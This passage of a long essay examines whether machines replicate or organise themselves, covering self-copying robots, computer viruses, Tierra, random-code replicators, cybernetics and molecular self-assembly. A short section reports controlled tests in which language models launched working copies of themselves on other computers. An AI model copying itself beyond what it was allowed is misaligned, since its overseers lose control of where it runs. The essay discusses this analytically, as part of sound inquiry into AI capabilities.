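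The bacterium builds its working parts from these molecules, including the rotary motors that turn the filaments it swims with. The robots at Cornell, MIT and Columbia all use motors made elsewhere. More importantly, the bacterium makes a complete set of the tools that make its parts, which no robot does. For example, a ribosome consists of RNA and more than fifty proteins. Existing ribosomes make the proteins, and enzymes, also made by ribosomes, produce the RNA. RepRap makes some of its own parts, but its motors, heater and electronics come from factories that it could not build.

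Bacteria have an advantage over robots because they make almost all of their tools with one process. Ribosomes string the same twenty amino acids together into thousands of different proteins, most of which fold into shape without machining. A robot needs metals, magnets, plastics and semiconductors, and each requires its own equipment. Wyder and colleagues cite the twenty amino acids as a reason to build robots from a few simple modules. But their modules are bars that each contain motors, batteries and a circuit board and cost more than $200 in materials, whereas an amino acid has at most 27 atoms. A bacterium can also make its own amino acids, while the robots can't make the bars they are built from.

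The bacterium inherits working ribosomes from its parent and needs them to make new ones. It also depends on other organisms for sugar, although some bacteria use sunlight to make their own from carbon dioxide.

### "Slightest degree" and "already"

Denton's claim that no machine replicates "even to the slightest degree" was false when he published it, because Penrose's blocks had copied themselves more than forty years earlier. The blocks are a machine even in Denton's narrow sense, since Penrose made each one separately and each keeps its shape outside the pair. The pair already in the tray determines which kind of pair forms, since the shaking is the same for both kinds. This weakens the objection Denton could make, that the person shaking the tray does the work. The objection is weaker still against the Cornell robot, which lifts its own cubes. Its builders concluded, contrary to Denton,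 that "mechanical self-reproduction is possible and not unique to biology".

These robots would not refute Denton if he had made the narrower claim that no machine replicates without ready-made parts that people supply. They also fit his contrast between machines, which are assembled, and organisms, whose parts make each other. The only apparent exception is xenobots, whose parts make each other because those parts are living frog cells that no engineer designed.

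So Kurzweil's reply that machines *already* use the principles of life was right about replication only in a weak sense. He could have cited a physical example, Penrose's blocks, instead of relying on software. But neither the blocks nor any later robot uses the principle most important to Denton's case. RepRap comes closest, because its printed parts help print more parts like them.

Progress since 2002 has been slow. The Cornell robot of 2005 assembled four modules and the MIT robot of 2024 assembled eight, and people supplied the modules both times. This gives some support to Denton's argument that failure so far should lower expectations, but the support is limited because few engineers have had much reason to try. Anyone who wants a second robot can buy one from a factory, and Wyder and colleagues expect industry to take up robots like theirs only when researchers can show a clear path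 to profit. A machine that made all its own parts would be most valuable where no factory can deliver, which is why NASA's engineers considered the Moon.

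## Programs that copy themselves

Kurzweil's own example of a replicating machine was software, which avoids the robots' main difficulty. A program consists entirely of instructions, which a computer can write as easily as it reads, so nobody has to supply motors or cubes for each copy. But a program needs a computer to run it, and no program makes the computer it runs on.

### Kurzweil's computer virus

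A classic computer virus is a short sequence of instructions hidden inside an ordinary program. When someone opens the program, the computer's processor also carries out the hidden instructions, which copy the whole sequence, including the instructions for copying, into other programs. The processor both executes the sequence and copies it, which are the same two ways that von Neumann used his tape.

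The host computer does everything else, supplying the processor, the storage, the electricity and the routines for finding and writing files. The virus's own instructions start the copying, though, so the computer does not copy the virus in the way a photocopier copies a page, which someone must first put on the glass. If a programmer deleted those instructions, the virus would stop spreading, even though the computer could copy files as well as before.

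Biological viruses, like computer viruses, rely on a host for most of the work of reproduction, so both are what Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproducers. The comparison is weaker beyond that, because the genes of a biological virus describe things other than themselves, such as a protein coat, which the cell then has to build. A computer virus has no body apart from its text, so its host only has to copy that text.

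Biological viruses also evolve, and influenza changes so quickly that its vaccine needs frequent updates. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and the rare errors are seldom useful. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray called ordinary machine code "brittle" because almost any random change breaks a working program. He concluded that computer viruses can replicate but cannot evolve. Some computer viruses scramble their code with each copy to avoid detection, but a programmer wrote the scrambling routine, and all the versions do the same thing.

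If a program counts as a machine, the computer virus is a fair counterexample to Denton's claim that no machine replicates even slightly. It is much weaker evidence for Kurzweil's larger claim that machines already use the principles of life.

### Tierra

Ray wanted programs that could evolve, so he designed an imaginary computer called Tierra and simulated it on real ones. Its language has only 32 instructions, so a random change to an instruction always produces another valid one. A Tierran program finds a routine by searching for a matching pattern of markers instead of going to a numbered address, an idea Ray took from how molecules recognise each other by shape. Because Tierra was simulated, nothing that evolved there could spread to real machines.

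Ray wrote one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, which he called the ancestor. It works as follows:

1. It searches for the markers at its two ends and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It obtains a free block of memory of that length from Tierra's operating system.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It carries out a "divide" instruction, and the operating system gives the new program a processor of its own.

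The ancestor has no separate tape, so it copies its working body directly, a method von Neumann had avoided. Ray compared the ancestor to the self-copying RNA that may have preceded DNA, because RNA can both carry information and do chemical work.

Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions, and about 375 copies and their unfinished offspring fill it to its 80% limit. A routine called the reaper then starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Tierra also flips a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and less often elsewhere in memory.

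Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run. One had only 45 instructions and came from a single flipped bit. The change turned the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program measured its length as 45 and copied only that much, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not replicate alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so they could use the copying routine of a neighbour a few hundred instructions away.

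Evolution then produced 79-instruction programs that resisted this parasite, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could overcome their resistance. In other runs, *hyper-parasites* appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest replicating program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. The largest had more than 23,000.

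Ray had not designed any of these relationships, and he says he built the ancestor only to replicate. But he did design the world around it, including its forgiving language, its supply of processors and the reaper. The programs were also tiny. At five bits per instruction, the ancestor holds 400 bits, while the genome of *E. coli* holds about nine million.

### Copying programs from random code

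Tierra began with a replicator that Ray had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators would appear in a system that started with none. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible values of a byte are instructions in BFF. Some of these instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a program can rewrite itself or its neighbour.

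In each round, or epoch, the researchers' software joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program of 128 bytes, and then separated the halves. It also changed a few bytes at random. Nothing in the set-up rewarded copying. To detect when replicators had taken over, the researchers measured how well the whole population compressed, since a memory full of copies compresses far more than random noise. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. One replicator copied itself backwards, one instruction at a time, which worked because its code read the same in both directions.

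They then varied the conditions to find out where the replicators came from.

| Conditions | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Usual set-up, 16,000 epochs | About 40% |
| No random mutation | About the same |
| No random mutation, pairings in a fixed sequence | About 50% |
| Usual set-up, 128 epochs only | 0.3% |
| 128 epochs, with one hand-written replicator added | 22% |

The short runs suggest that the initial random strings rarely contained a replicator that went on to spread. Replicators also arose in the runs without mutation, so random changes were not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

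A follow-up by some of the same researchers revises that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a direct test for replicators. It runs a program beside random bytes, repeats this with the resulting copy, and checks how much of the program survives after five rounds, so they could detect the first replicator even if it died out. They had to test about 5 million programs on average to find one when programs interacted in pairs, and about 29 million when they generated strings completely at random. When they made half of the random bytes instructions, they needed only about 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

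Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator. The comparison favours random search somewhat, because the researchers adjusted the random bytes using their knowledge of what a replicator needs. Without that adjustment, random search was slower than interaction, and mutating existing programs one byte in a hundred at a time was almost a hundred times slower. Interaction is still essential for a takeover, because a replicator can spread only by overwriting other programs.

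The choice of language matters at least as much. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into a neighbour, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. No replicator appeared by itself in SUBLEQ, or in a variant with a 25-byte replicator, but one added by hand often took over quickly. The language, like the rules Langton chose for his loop, already provides part of the mechanism for copying.

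Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, show how this work can shift between program and processor. They used random 32-byte programs for a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor. Each program's task was to calculate the value of a particular polynomial. Solving the task made a program more likely to meet another one but did not copy it, so it still had to replicate by itself.

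The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve tasks. Later replicators used a single Z80 instruction, LDIR, to copy a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for arithmetic. When the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions, a more elaborate replicator evolved, with a loop that copied one byte at a time. It took over much more slowly, and did so consistently only when the programs had tasks to solve. The programs had therefore evolved a substitute for the removed instructions, though they still relied on the processor to carry out every instruction.

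*Self-replication and Computational Universality* argues that this limitation applies to all such programs. They copy a description, and the computer does what von Neumann's constructor would do. His pattern and Langton's loop contain their own construction machinery, and the grid around them follows much simpler rules. Even a self-printing program outputs only the text for a copier, not a working one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that the interpreter, the software that carries out the BFF instructions, stays fixed. It compares the BFF replicators with the "numerical organisms" of Nils Barricelli, who found in the 1950s that self-copying patterns of numbers could arise from simple rules not designed to produce them.

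### Ray's objection to Kurzweil

Ray also contributed to the 2002 volume that contained Denton's essay, and he disagreed with both Denton and Kurzweil. He had no doubt that programs could replicate and evolve, but in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* he rejected Kurzweil's proposal to create intelligent machines by copying human brains into computers.

Ray argues that the brain is a chemical organ whose workings depend on its materials. Besides the signals at the junctions between neurons, it uses hormones carried in the blood and nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the tissue. The blood supply both keeps the neurons alive and carries information, so engineers could not copy the information processing without the life support. A copy of the same structure in metal would do something entirely different. To preserve the function, engineers would have to work out what each chemical process does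 and find an electronic process that does the same. Kurzweil had presented copying as a way to avoid needing so much understanding.

This is a strong objection to copying a brain without understanding it, but a weaker one to Kurzweil's more careful claim, which Ray also quotes, that engineers must first understand the brain's main mechanisms for processing information. Ray thinks electronics could never reproduce those mechanisms exactly. But an emulation may not need to be exact, and Ray does not establish how close it would have to be to produce a mind.

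Ray preferred to let intelligence evolve in computers. He imagined metal robots that had never encountered organic life. Given a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water, they might think of making molecular switches, but never neurons. He believed that people are similarly unable to imagine what intelligence would naturally look like in a computer. Evolution has no preconceptions, so he proposed "wildlife reserves" in cyberspace, where programs could evolve on spare computing power. People could look for useful programs there, but any intelligence that emerged would be alien to us.

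Ray was not confident that any would emerge. He accepted that computers would match the brain in raw power, but pointed out that software's organisation does not improve according to Moore's Law. Evolution had produced human minds, but only in carbon chemistry, and the digital organisms of the time contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information. He compared evolution to an artist who might paint brilliantly in oils but be unable to carve stone. Even a sceptic need not take Denton's last step, since Ray believed that machines could have the "lesser" powers of replication and evolution and was still unsure that they would ever have minds.

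### Language models and their copies

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much larger programs that can also be copied. In controlled tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers had these models launch working copies of themselves on other computers.

The information copied to the other computer was mostly the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The rest was the software that runs the model and connects it to other programs. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

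The processors and the power supply already existed, and they limit replication just as the supply of cubes limited the Cornell robot. If there are 16 suitable computers and each can run one copy, a single model could become 16 in four doublings. A seventeenth copy would need another computer, which only factories can make. The model makes none of the hardware, so its parts closure is zero when measured over the whole working system, although the copy is complete when measured over the software alone. Calling the result self-replication is therefore confusing unless one says which system is meant.

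The weights do resemble a genetic code in one respect. Changes made to them before copying appear in the copy, whereas anything the original worked out during its current task is missing from the copy unless it is saved and copied too. But Tierra's ancestor does nothing except copy itself, while a language model can copy itself because it has learned to operate computers in general. Developers ordinarily do the copying themselves, since they run many copies of each model to serve their users.

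Helping to build a successor is different from copying. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses Claude in its own development work, so existing models help to build later ones. Developers can give a successor a different design and train it on different data, and its weights may not derive directly from the earlier model's. It may also be more capable than its predecessor, which exact copying cannot achieve. Von Neumann wanted to explain how a machine could produce something more complicated than itself, and in that respect building successors is closer to his problem than copying weights is.

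It is less like reproduction. As with the steam engine and its drawings, if anything reproduces here, it is the whole enterprise of staff, models, computers and chip factories. That would be true even if Claude did all of the research, because somebody would still have to make the chips.

### Simulation and real replication

So far I have treated copying inside a computer as real copying, but some critics would call it only a simulation. Langton, who designed the loop and helped found the field of artificial life, took the boldest position on this. The philosopher Eric Olson quotes Langton's hope for computer models so lifelike that they would become "examples of life themselves" (*The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, 1997). Langton argued that any definition of life broad enough to include all known organisms would also include certain computer processes. Ray similarly said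 he intended to "synthesize rather than simulate life", and counted a system as living if it replicates itself and can evolve without a fixed limit. In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994), he described digital evolution as a new instance of evolution, in a logical rather than a physical medium.

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee objected that a simulation never becomes the thing it simulates, however accurate it is. Christian Hubert's online entry *simulation* quotes Pattee's 1989 definition, in which a simulation maps observable features of a system onto symbols. Pattee contrasted this with a *realisation*, which replaces the original by doing its job. An artificial heart is a realisation because it pumps blood, which a computer model of a heart cannot do. Olson quotes a similar objection from Stevan Harnad, that a simulated organism is no more alive than "a virtual furnace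 is hot".

The philosopher Mark Bedau lists Pattee among those who ridicule the idea that a computer simulation could be alive, whereas Olson lists him among its guarded supporters. Each is partly right. Pattee denied that simulating life is enough to create it, but he left open that an artificial organism might be a realisation of life if it could make its own measurements.

Defenders of artificial life reply that a running computer is a physical object. Brian Keeley, whom Olson quotes, said that the programs in a world modelled on Tierra behave biologically because of that world's *physical* properties. Olson takes this reply seriously and asks what the supposed organism would be made of. He argues that it cannot be a pattern of pure information, because abstract patterns never change and living things do. Calling it an electronic process doesn't help either, he argues, because an elephant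 is alive but the process of its metabolism is not. He concludes that the most defensible candidate is a physical thing made of some of the metal and silicon inside the computer. It would grow by taking over more of the circuits and leave "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped. Olson calls this hypothesis bold but not obviously absurd.

Whether a program replicates is a separate question from whether it is alive, and is much easier to answer. Simulating a dividing bacterium produces no new bacteria. The MIT swarm of 2022 likewise only simulated replication, because it was supposed to produce more physical robots and a simulation cannot. But when the Tierran ancestor copies itself, the program occupies two regions of the computer's memory instead of one. A computer virus also replicates, because it produces more of the same virus.

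Harnad's objection does not undermine the claim that programs copy themselves. He could say that Tierra's "parasites" and "deaths" are only Ray's interpretation of changes in memory, which someone else might interpret as bookkeeping, but there would still be two copies of the program. A critic could reply that even "the same program" depends on interpretation, since two kinds of memory chip may store it in physically different ways. That is true, but we can test whether the copies are the same program by running both and checking that each does what the original did, including making further copies.

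Pattee has a better objection to treating such copying as a model of life. In *The Physics of Symbols*, he argues that abstract computer models leave out the microscopic laws of physics and apply equally to living and lifeless systems, so they cannot show what distinguishes the two. A Tierran program does replicate, but the computer supplies its raw materials and holds it together, and those tasks are most of what makes replication hard for a bacterium.

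Whether a program could be alive remains an open question. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004) argues that the debate is deadlocked, partly because there is no agreed definition of life and partly because the belief that life is a kind of computation still rests on faith. *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (Chu and Ho, 2007) found neither a convincing example of a living program nor a firm argument that there could not be one. But Denton claimed that no machine replicates, and a program can refute that without being alive.

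## What counts as self-organisation

Denton's claim that no machine organises itself also depends on how self-organisation is defined. The most demanding definition comes from section 65 of Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which compares a watch with a living thing. Each wheel in a watch moves other wheels, so each is there for the sake of the rest, but no wheel makes another. For the same reason, Kant wrote, a watch does not produce other watches, replace its own missing parts or repair itself when it goes wrong. A living thing does all of this because its parts produce one another, and Kant called it a "self-organizing being". His example, in the previous section, was a tree, whose branches grow leaves that in turn keep the tree alive.

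Denton's list of vital powers is much like Kant's, but Kant drew a more cautious conclusion. He thought people have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, because human minds cannot make sense of them otherwise. He did not claim to know that organisms really are a separate category of being.

### The weaker sense

Scientists today usually mean something much weaker by self-organisation. In *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024), Carlos Gershenson declines to define the term but suggests using it when a system's elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour. A flock of starlings fits, because the birds respond to one another and no leader directs them. Gershenson thinks the label is useful only to someone interested in how the small and large scales affect each other. For instance, people create fashions, which then influence how people dress. But calling a population self-organising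 would add nothing to our understanding of its average height.

Convection cells are a standard example from physics. If someone gently heats a thin layer of oil from below, heat passes up through it while the oil stays still. Above a certain temperature difference, the oil starts to turn over in regular rolls, with warm oil rising along one side of each roll and cooler oil sinking along the other. Whether this happens depends on the Rayleigh number,

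Ra = *gα*Δ*Td*³ / *νκ*,

where *g* is the strength of gravity, *α* is how much the liquid expands for each degree of warming, Δ*T* is the temperature difference between bottom and top, *d* is the depth, *ν* is the liquid's viscosity and *κ* is how fast heat spreads through it. Between two rigid plates, the rolls begin when Ra passes about 1,708. Because the depth is cubed, a layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of the temperature difference.

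The rolls organise themselves in the weak sense, because nobody arranges them and no molecule contains a plan of them. They don't organise themselves in Kant's sense, because the oil exists before they form and remains after they stop.

Researchers disagree about whether self-assembly counts as self-organisation. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), the term is usually used broadly enough to include it, but some researchers reserve it for processes far from equilibrium, which need a continuous flow of energy. Convection meets this condition, since the rolls disappear when the heating stops. The formation of a salt crystal or a virus's protein shell does not, because the finished structure can last without a supply of energy.

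Even the weak sense contradicts a common intuition. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Self-Organization* (1997), calls something self-organising if it tends to become more organised when left to itself. We usually expect the opposite, and assume that somebody is responsible for a high degree of order. Shalizi describes this expectation as the heart of the argument from design, and says that many known cases show it to be wrong. The rolls in the oil are one example. Such cases matter more to the Discovery Institute, which sponsored the book containing Denton's essay, than to Denton, who did not appeal to a designer.

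### Ashby's fixed rule

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby brought the phrase "self-organizing system" into modern use. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) reported that it had been "widely denied" that a machine could follow fixed laws and still spontaneously change its own organisation. Denton would make the same denial in 2002. Ashby thought the question important because the nervous system seemed to do both.

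Ashby argued that a machine can appear to reorganise itself if one of its variables stays constant for a long time and then jumps. For example, a music box with two cylinders might have a hidden catch that slips after a hundred turns and swaps one cylinder for the other. A listener would hear the tune change for no apparent reason, but anyone who included the catch in the description would see a single mechanism whose behaviour was determined from the start.

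By 1962 Ashby had turned this into an argument that nothing strictly organises itself, which Shalizi summarises in another notebook, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby defined a system's organisation as the rule that takes its present state to its next one. To organise itself, a system would have to change that rule, and it might seem to do so in two ways.

1. The rule could depend on the system's own state. Suppose a machine follows rule *f* when it is cold and rule *g* when it is hot. Then a single larger rule, "apply *f* if cold and *g* if hot", describes the machine at all times, and this larger rule never changes.
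2. The rule could depend on an input from outside, such as a person turning a dial. The rule then really does change, but the system has not changed it by itself. If we count the person as part of the system, we are back to the first case, with one fixed rule for machine and person together.

*More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine can appear to organise itself only when coupled to another machine. In 1948 he had built the homeostat, a device that illustrates this. It had four units, each with a magnet that affected the other three, and it was stable if all the magnets settled near the middle of their range. When a magnet strayed too far, a switch changed that unit's electrical settings to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Each switch had 25 positions, so there were 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. The homeostat kept switching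 until it reached a stable one. Jeffrey Goldstein, in an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), attributes the homeostat's behaviour entirely to this random resetting rather than to any inborn tendency to change.

The argument is valid, but Shalizi rightly objects that most people who speak of self-organisation do not mean a change in the ultimate rule. The argument also does not help Denton, because it applies to organisms as much as to machines. A fertilised egg obeys the same laws of chemistry throughout its development, and whatever those laws do not determine comes from its surroundings, so in this strict sense it does not organise itself either.

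Ashby still thought that machines could select. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes his reply to the saying that they cannot: "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". In this sense, a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl has selected that position. According to Shalizi, Ashby held that any deterministic system would eventually evolve its own sort of life and intelligence, "possibly in the zero degree". That qualification leaves little of the claim, because a system with no life or intelligence would satisfy it. Shalizi adds that some chaotic systems never settle down, so Ashby was also wrong to say that every isolated system does.

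### Measuring order

In 1959 the physicist Heinz von Foerster told a conference on self-organising systems that there were no such things. *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003), a collection of his essays, gives the reason. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, or roughly disorder, cannot fall in a system sealed off from everything else. If one part of the system becomes more orderly, the rest must become more disorderly by at least as much. A system can therefore organise itself only by making its surroundings more disorderly, and von Foerster kept using the term in that sense. The oil, for example, needs a stove below and cooler air above, and a bacterium needs sugar.

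In the same talk, printed in 1960, he measured order with a formula that he took from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had called the quantity redundancy:

*R* = 1 − *H*/*H*max.

Here *H* is our uncertainty about the system's state, and *H*max is the greatest uncertainty possible with the same set of states. *H*, in bits, is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the states, where *p* is the probability of each state. *R* is 0 when every state is equally likely and 1 when the state is certain. Von Foerster counted a system as self-organising while *R* is rising.

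Suppose a cat sleeps on one of four chairs. At first it is equally likely to choose any of them, so *H* is 2 bits, the maximum, and *R* is 0. Later it chooses one chair with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

- The favourite chair contributes −0.7 × log₂ 0.7, or about 0.36 bits.
- The other three contribute about 0.33 bits each, or 1.00 in total.
- *H* is therefore about 1.36 bits, and *R* is 1 − 1.36/2, or about 0.32.

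*R* can also rise because *H*max does. If the owner buys twelve more chairs and the cat ignores them, *H* is still 1.36 bits, but with sixteen chairs *H*max is 4 bits and *R* rises to about 0.66. Von Foerster accepted growth of this kind as self-organisation, as long as something keeps *H* from rising as the system grows. Pouring sand into a bucket would not qualify, because the new grains land in no particular order. In a 1961 handout quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby argued that *H*max increases only when somebody redefines the system, so only a fall in *H* should count. This example supports Ashby, since the cat's habits have not changed, but his rule also excludes increases in *R* that come from an organism's real growth.

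A more serious difficulty is that *R* depends on how an observer describes the system. Gershenson and Heylighen's *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (2003) gives a four-state example that also works for chairs. Suppose there is one red chair and one blue chair by the door, and one of each by the fire. At first, the probability that the cat is on a particular chair is 0.1 for each chair by the door and 0.4 for each by the fire. Later, it is 0.2 for each red chair and 0.3 for each blue one.

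| What the observer records | *R* at first | *R* later |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four chairs | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Colour only | 0 | 0.03 |
| Place only | 0.28 | 0 |

An observer who records only the colour sees the cat become slightly more organised, while one who records only the place sees all order disappear. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of modelling systems rather than a special class of systems. On their view, even a gas spreading evenly through a bottle organises itself, if somebody calls evenness order. This is a good reason not to rely much on *R*, or on the weak sense in general, when arguing about whether machines differ from organisms. Kant's sense doesn't have this problem, because a kidney can't grow without a heart, however anyone groups the states.

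Von Foerster also described how disorder could help to produce order. He imagined small cubes with a magnet on each face, floating among glass pebbles in a shaken box. If every face has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel each other and little happens. With a suitable mixture of north and south faces, the shaking brings the cubes together in positions where they stick, forming an elaborate structure. He called this "order from noise". Penrose's wooden blocks work in much the same way. Although the shaking is random, the pattern depends on how somebody magnetised the cubes' faces.

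### Genetic algorithms and neural networks

A genetic algorithm meets the weak definition. It also meets von Foerster's, because the first generation contains many different candidates and later ones contain more and more copies of a few successful designs, so *R* rises. But *R* would rise just as much if an engineer designing an aircraft wing reversed the fitness function by mistake and the population converged on the worst possible design. Ashby distinguished an increase in order from an improvement when he described one kind of self-organisation as "changing from a bad way of behaving to a good", and in a genetic algorithm the engineer decides what counts as good.

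Some evolutionary algorithms also appear to change their own rules. In the 1970s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed versions in which each candidate carries a number that sets the size of its mutations. Offspring inherit this number with small changes, so selection adjusts the search method as well as the candidates. This meets the stricter definitions that require a system to alter its own rules. Ashby would have replied that the procedure for altering them stays fixed, but he would have said the same of natural selection.

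Kurzweil called genetic algorithms "top-down" in 2002 and "bottom-up" in 2005, in otherwise very similar wording. Denton had written that engineers who wanted to make new organic forms would have to design "from the top down", and Kurzweil wanted to say that he and others already did. Both descriptions are defensible. The fitness function scores the whole design at once, which is top-down, but the overall shape is unplanned and emerges from many small changes, which is bottom-up. The change in wording doesn't weaken Kurzweil's argument, but it suggests that neither term explains much.

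Neural networks have a better historical claim to the name. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the term originally meant a system that changes its basic structure as a result of its experience and environment. The entry credits the term to Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who used it in 1954 for a small neural network they simulated on a computer, although Ashby's paper was seven years older.

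A network today consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program runs the network on an example, calculates a number *L* for how wrong its output is, and works out how *L* would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger. It then adjusts every weight by the rule

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (change in *L* per unit of *w*),

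where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If increasing a weight raises the error at a rate of 2 and *η* is 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.02. It repeats this for every weight and for a great many examples.

The designers choose nearly everything except the weights, including how the units connect, what counts as an error, which examples to use, the value of *η* and when to stop training. They usually could not say what any one weight is for. Developers of language models normally stop changing the weights before they release a model, so the released model no longer organises itself even in this sense, although its behaviour still depends on the text it receives.

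Other networks learn without anyone marking their answers. In the 1980s the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen devised a *self-organising map*, a grid of units that each hold a list of numbers. For each example, the program finds the unit whose numbers are closest to the example's, then moves the numbers of that unit and its neighbours a little closer to them. After many examples, neighbouring units match similar examples. If the examples are colours, reds gather in one part of the grid and greens in another. Kohonen designed the rule that makes neighbours alike, but nobody specifies where on the grid each colour should go.

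Kurzweil thought that brains develop in a similar way. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he estimated that the human genome has only about 23 million bytes of useful information, while a description of the brain's connections would need about a million times as much. He inferred that the genome specifies processes that start with random wiring, which then organises itself as a person encounters the world. In roughly the same way, a short training program can produce a network with billions of weights. Kurzweil also denied that anyone could reach human-level intelligence with just an enormous genetic algorithm, and expected engineers to need models of hundreds of brain regions as well.

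The comparison between training a neural network and the development of a child's brain is fair for information but not for materials. Training changes numbers in a computer's memory without changing the chips, whereas a child's brain grows new connections from proteins and fats that its own cells make.

### Robot swarms and artificial tissue

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University reported that 1,024 small robots had arranged themselves into shapes, including a star and the letter K. Each robot was about three centimetres wide, moved by vibrating its stiff legs, and could exchange infrared signals only with others a few robot-widths away. The researchers gave all the robots the same program and a picture of the shape, and placed four by hand to mark where it should begin. The others then took turns to move around the edge of the crowd. They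 calculated their positions by measuring their distances from neighbours that had already calculated theirs. They stopped once they were inside the shape, and the whole process took about twelve hours.

No central computer directed the robots, so the swarm organised itself in the weak sense. But every robot carried the complete plan, so the swarm did not meet the definition of self-organisation as order without an outside plan. In 2018 Ivan Slavkov and colleagues gave 300 robots of the same kind no picture of a final shape, only rules based on Alan Turing's theory of how animals get their spots. Each robot kept track of the levels of two imaginary chemicals, which spread between neighbours and reacted with each other until patches of high concentration formed. Robots at the edge of the swarm moved towards these patches, so the swarm grew blunt limbs there. The limbs were different each time,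 and the swarm could grow new ones after the researchers cut some off. Although the star looks more impressive, these limbs are better evidence of self-organisation because no robot carried a plan of them.

*Neural cellular automata* have gone furthest with regrowth. Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Michael Levin published the best-known examples in 2020. Each cell in a grid holds sixteen numbers, four of which set its colour and transparency. At each step, a small neural network with about 8,000 weights uses the numbers in a cell and its eight neighbours to calculate the changes to that cell. Every cell uses the same network. To train it, the researchers started with one active cell, let the pattern develop for 64 to 96 steps, compared the result with a target picture of a lizard, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

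The first lizards looked right at the end of that period, but many then swelled out of shape or died away, because the researchers had not trained the network to maintain them. They next trained it on patterns that had already grown, so that it learned to keep them stable. Finally, they erased parts of some lizards during training, and after that a lizard that lost its tail could grow another.

This comes closer to Kant's idea than the swarms do. A cell becomes active only when an active cell is next to it, so within the image the parts do produce one another. But the computer supplies and runs the grid, and the cells don't make the network they use. The researchers also chose the shape that the lizard regrows, whereas a flatworm's shape has no target outside the worm, unless natural selection counts as one.

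Transferring this to hardware has been slow. In 2021 another group grew three-dimensional structures in the video game Minecraft, including simple working machines that could regrow missing parts. In 2022 researchers put similar networks into physical tiles that communicate only with their neighbours. Together the tiles could identify the shape somebody had arranged them in, but they did not grow. The Columbia robot, which a person steered as it swapped a bar with a flat battery for a fresh one, is still about as close as physical machines have come to regeneration.

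### Molecules that fold and join

Denton supported his general claims with two specific ones that are easier to check. He said that no machine had achieved self-assembly and that nobody had designed a protein, "even one consisting of only 100 components".

He was wrong about self-assembly in 2002. Penrose's blocks had hooked themselves together in a shaken tray in the 1950s, and in 1998 Erik Winfree, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues had designed small DNA tiles that joined into flat crystals with a regular pattern. In DNA, the base A binds to T and C binds to G, so they could control which tiles stuck together by choosing the sequences at the edges.

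Paul Rothemund made the method far more flexible in 2006 with DNA origami. He mixed one long strand of virus DNA, about 7,000 letters long, with more than 200 short strands, each of which could bind to two or more distant places on the long one. As the heated mixture cooled, the short strands pulled the long one into a flat shape about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. He made stars, triangles and smiling faces, billions at a time. Nothing put the strands in place, but machines had made the short ones and a virus had supplied the long one.

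Protein designers have since imitated virus shells, the kind of example Denton used. SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022, contains hollow, computer-designed particles, each with 120 protein subunits. The manufacturer produces two kinds of building block separately, and they join into particles by themselves when mixed.

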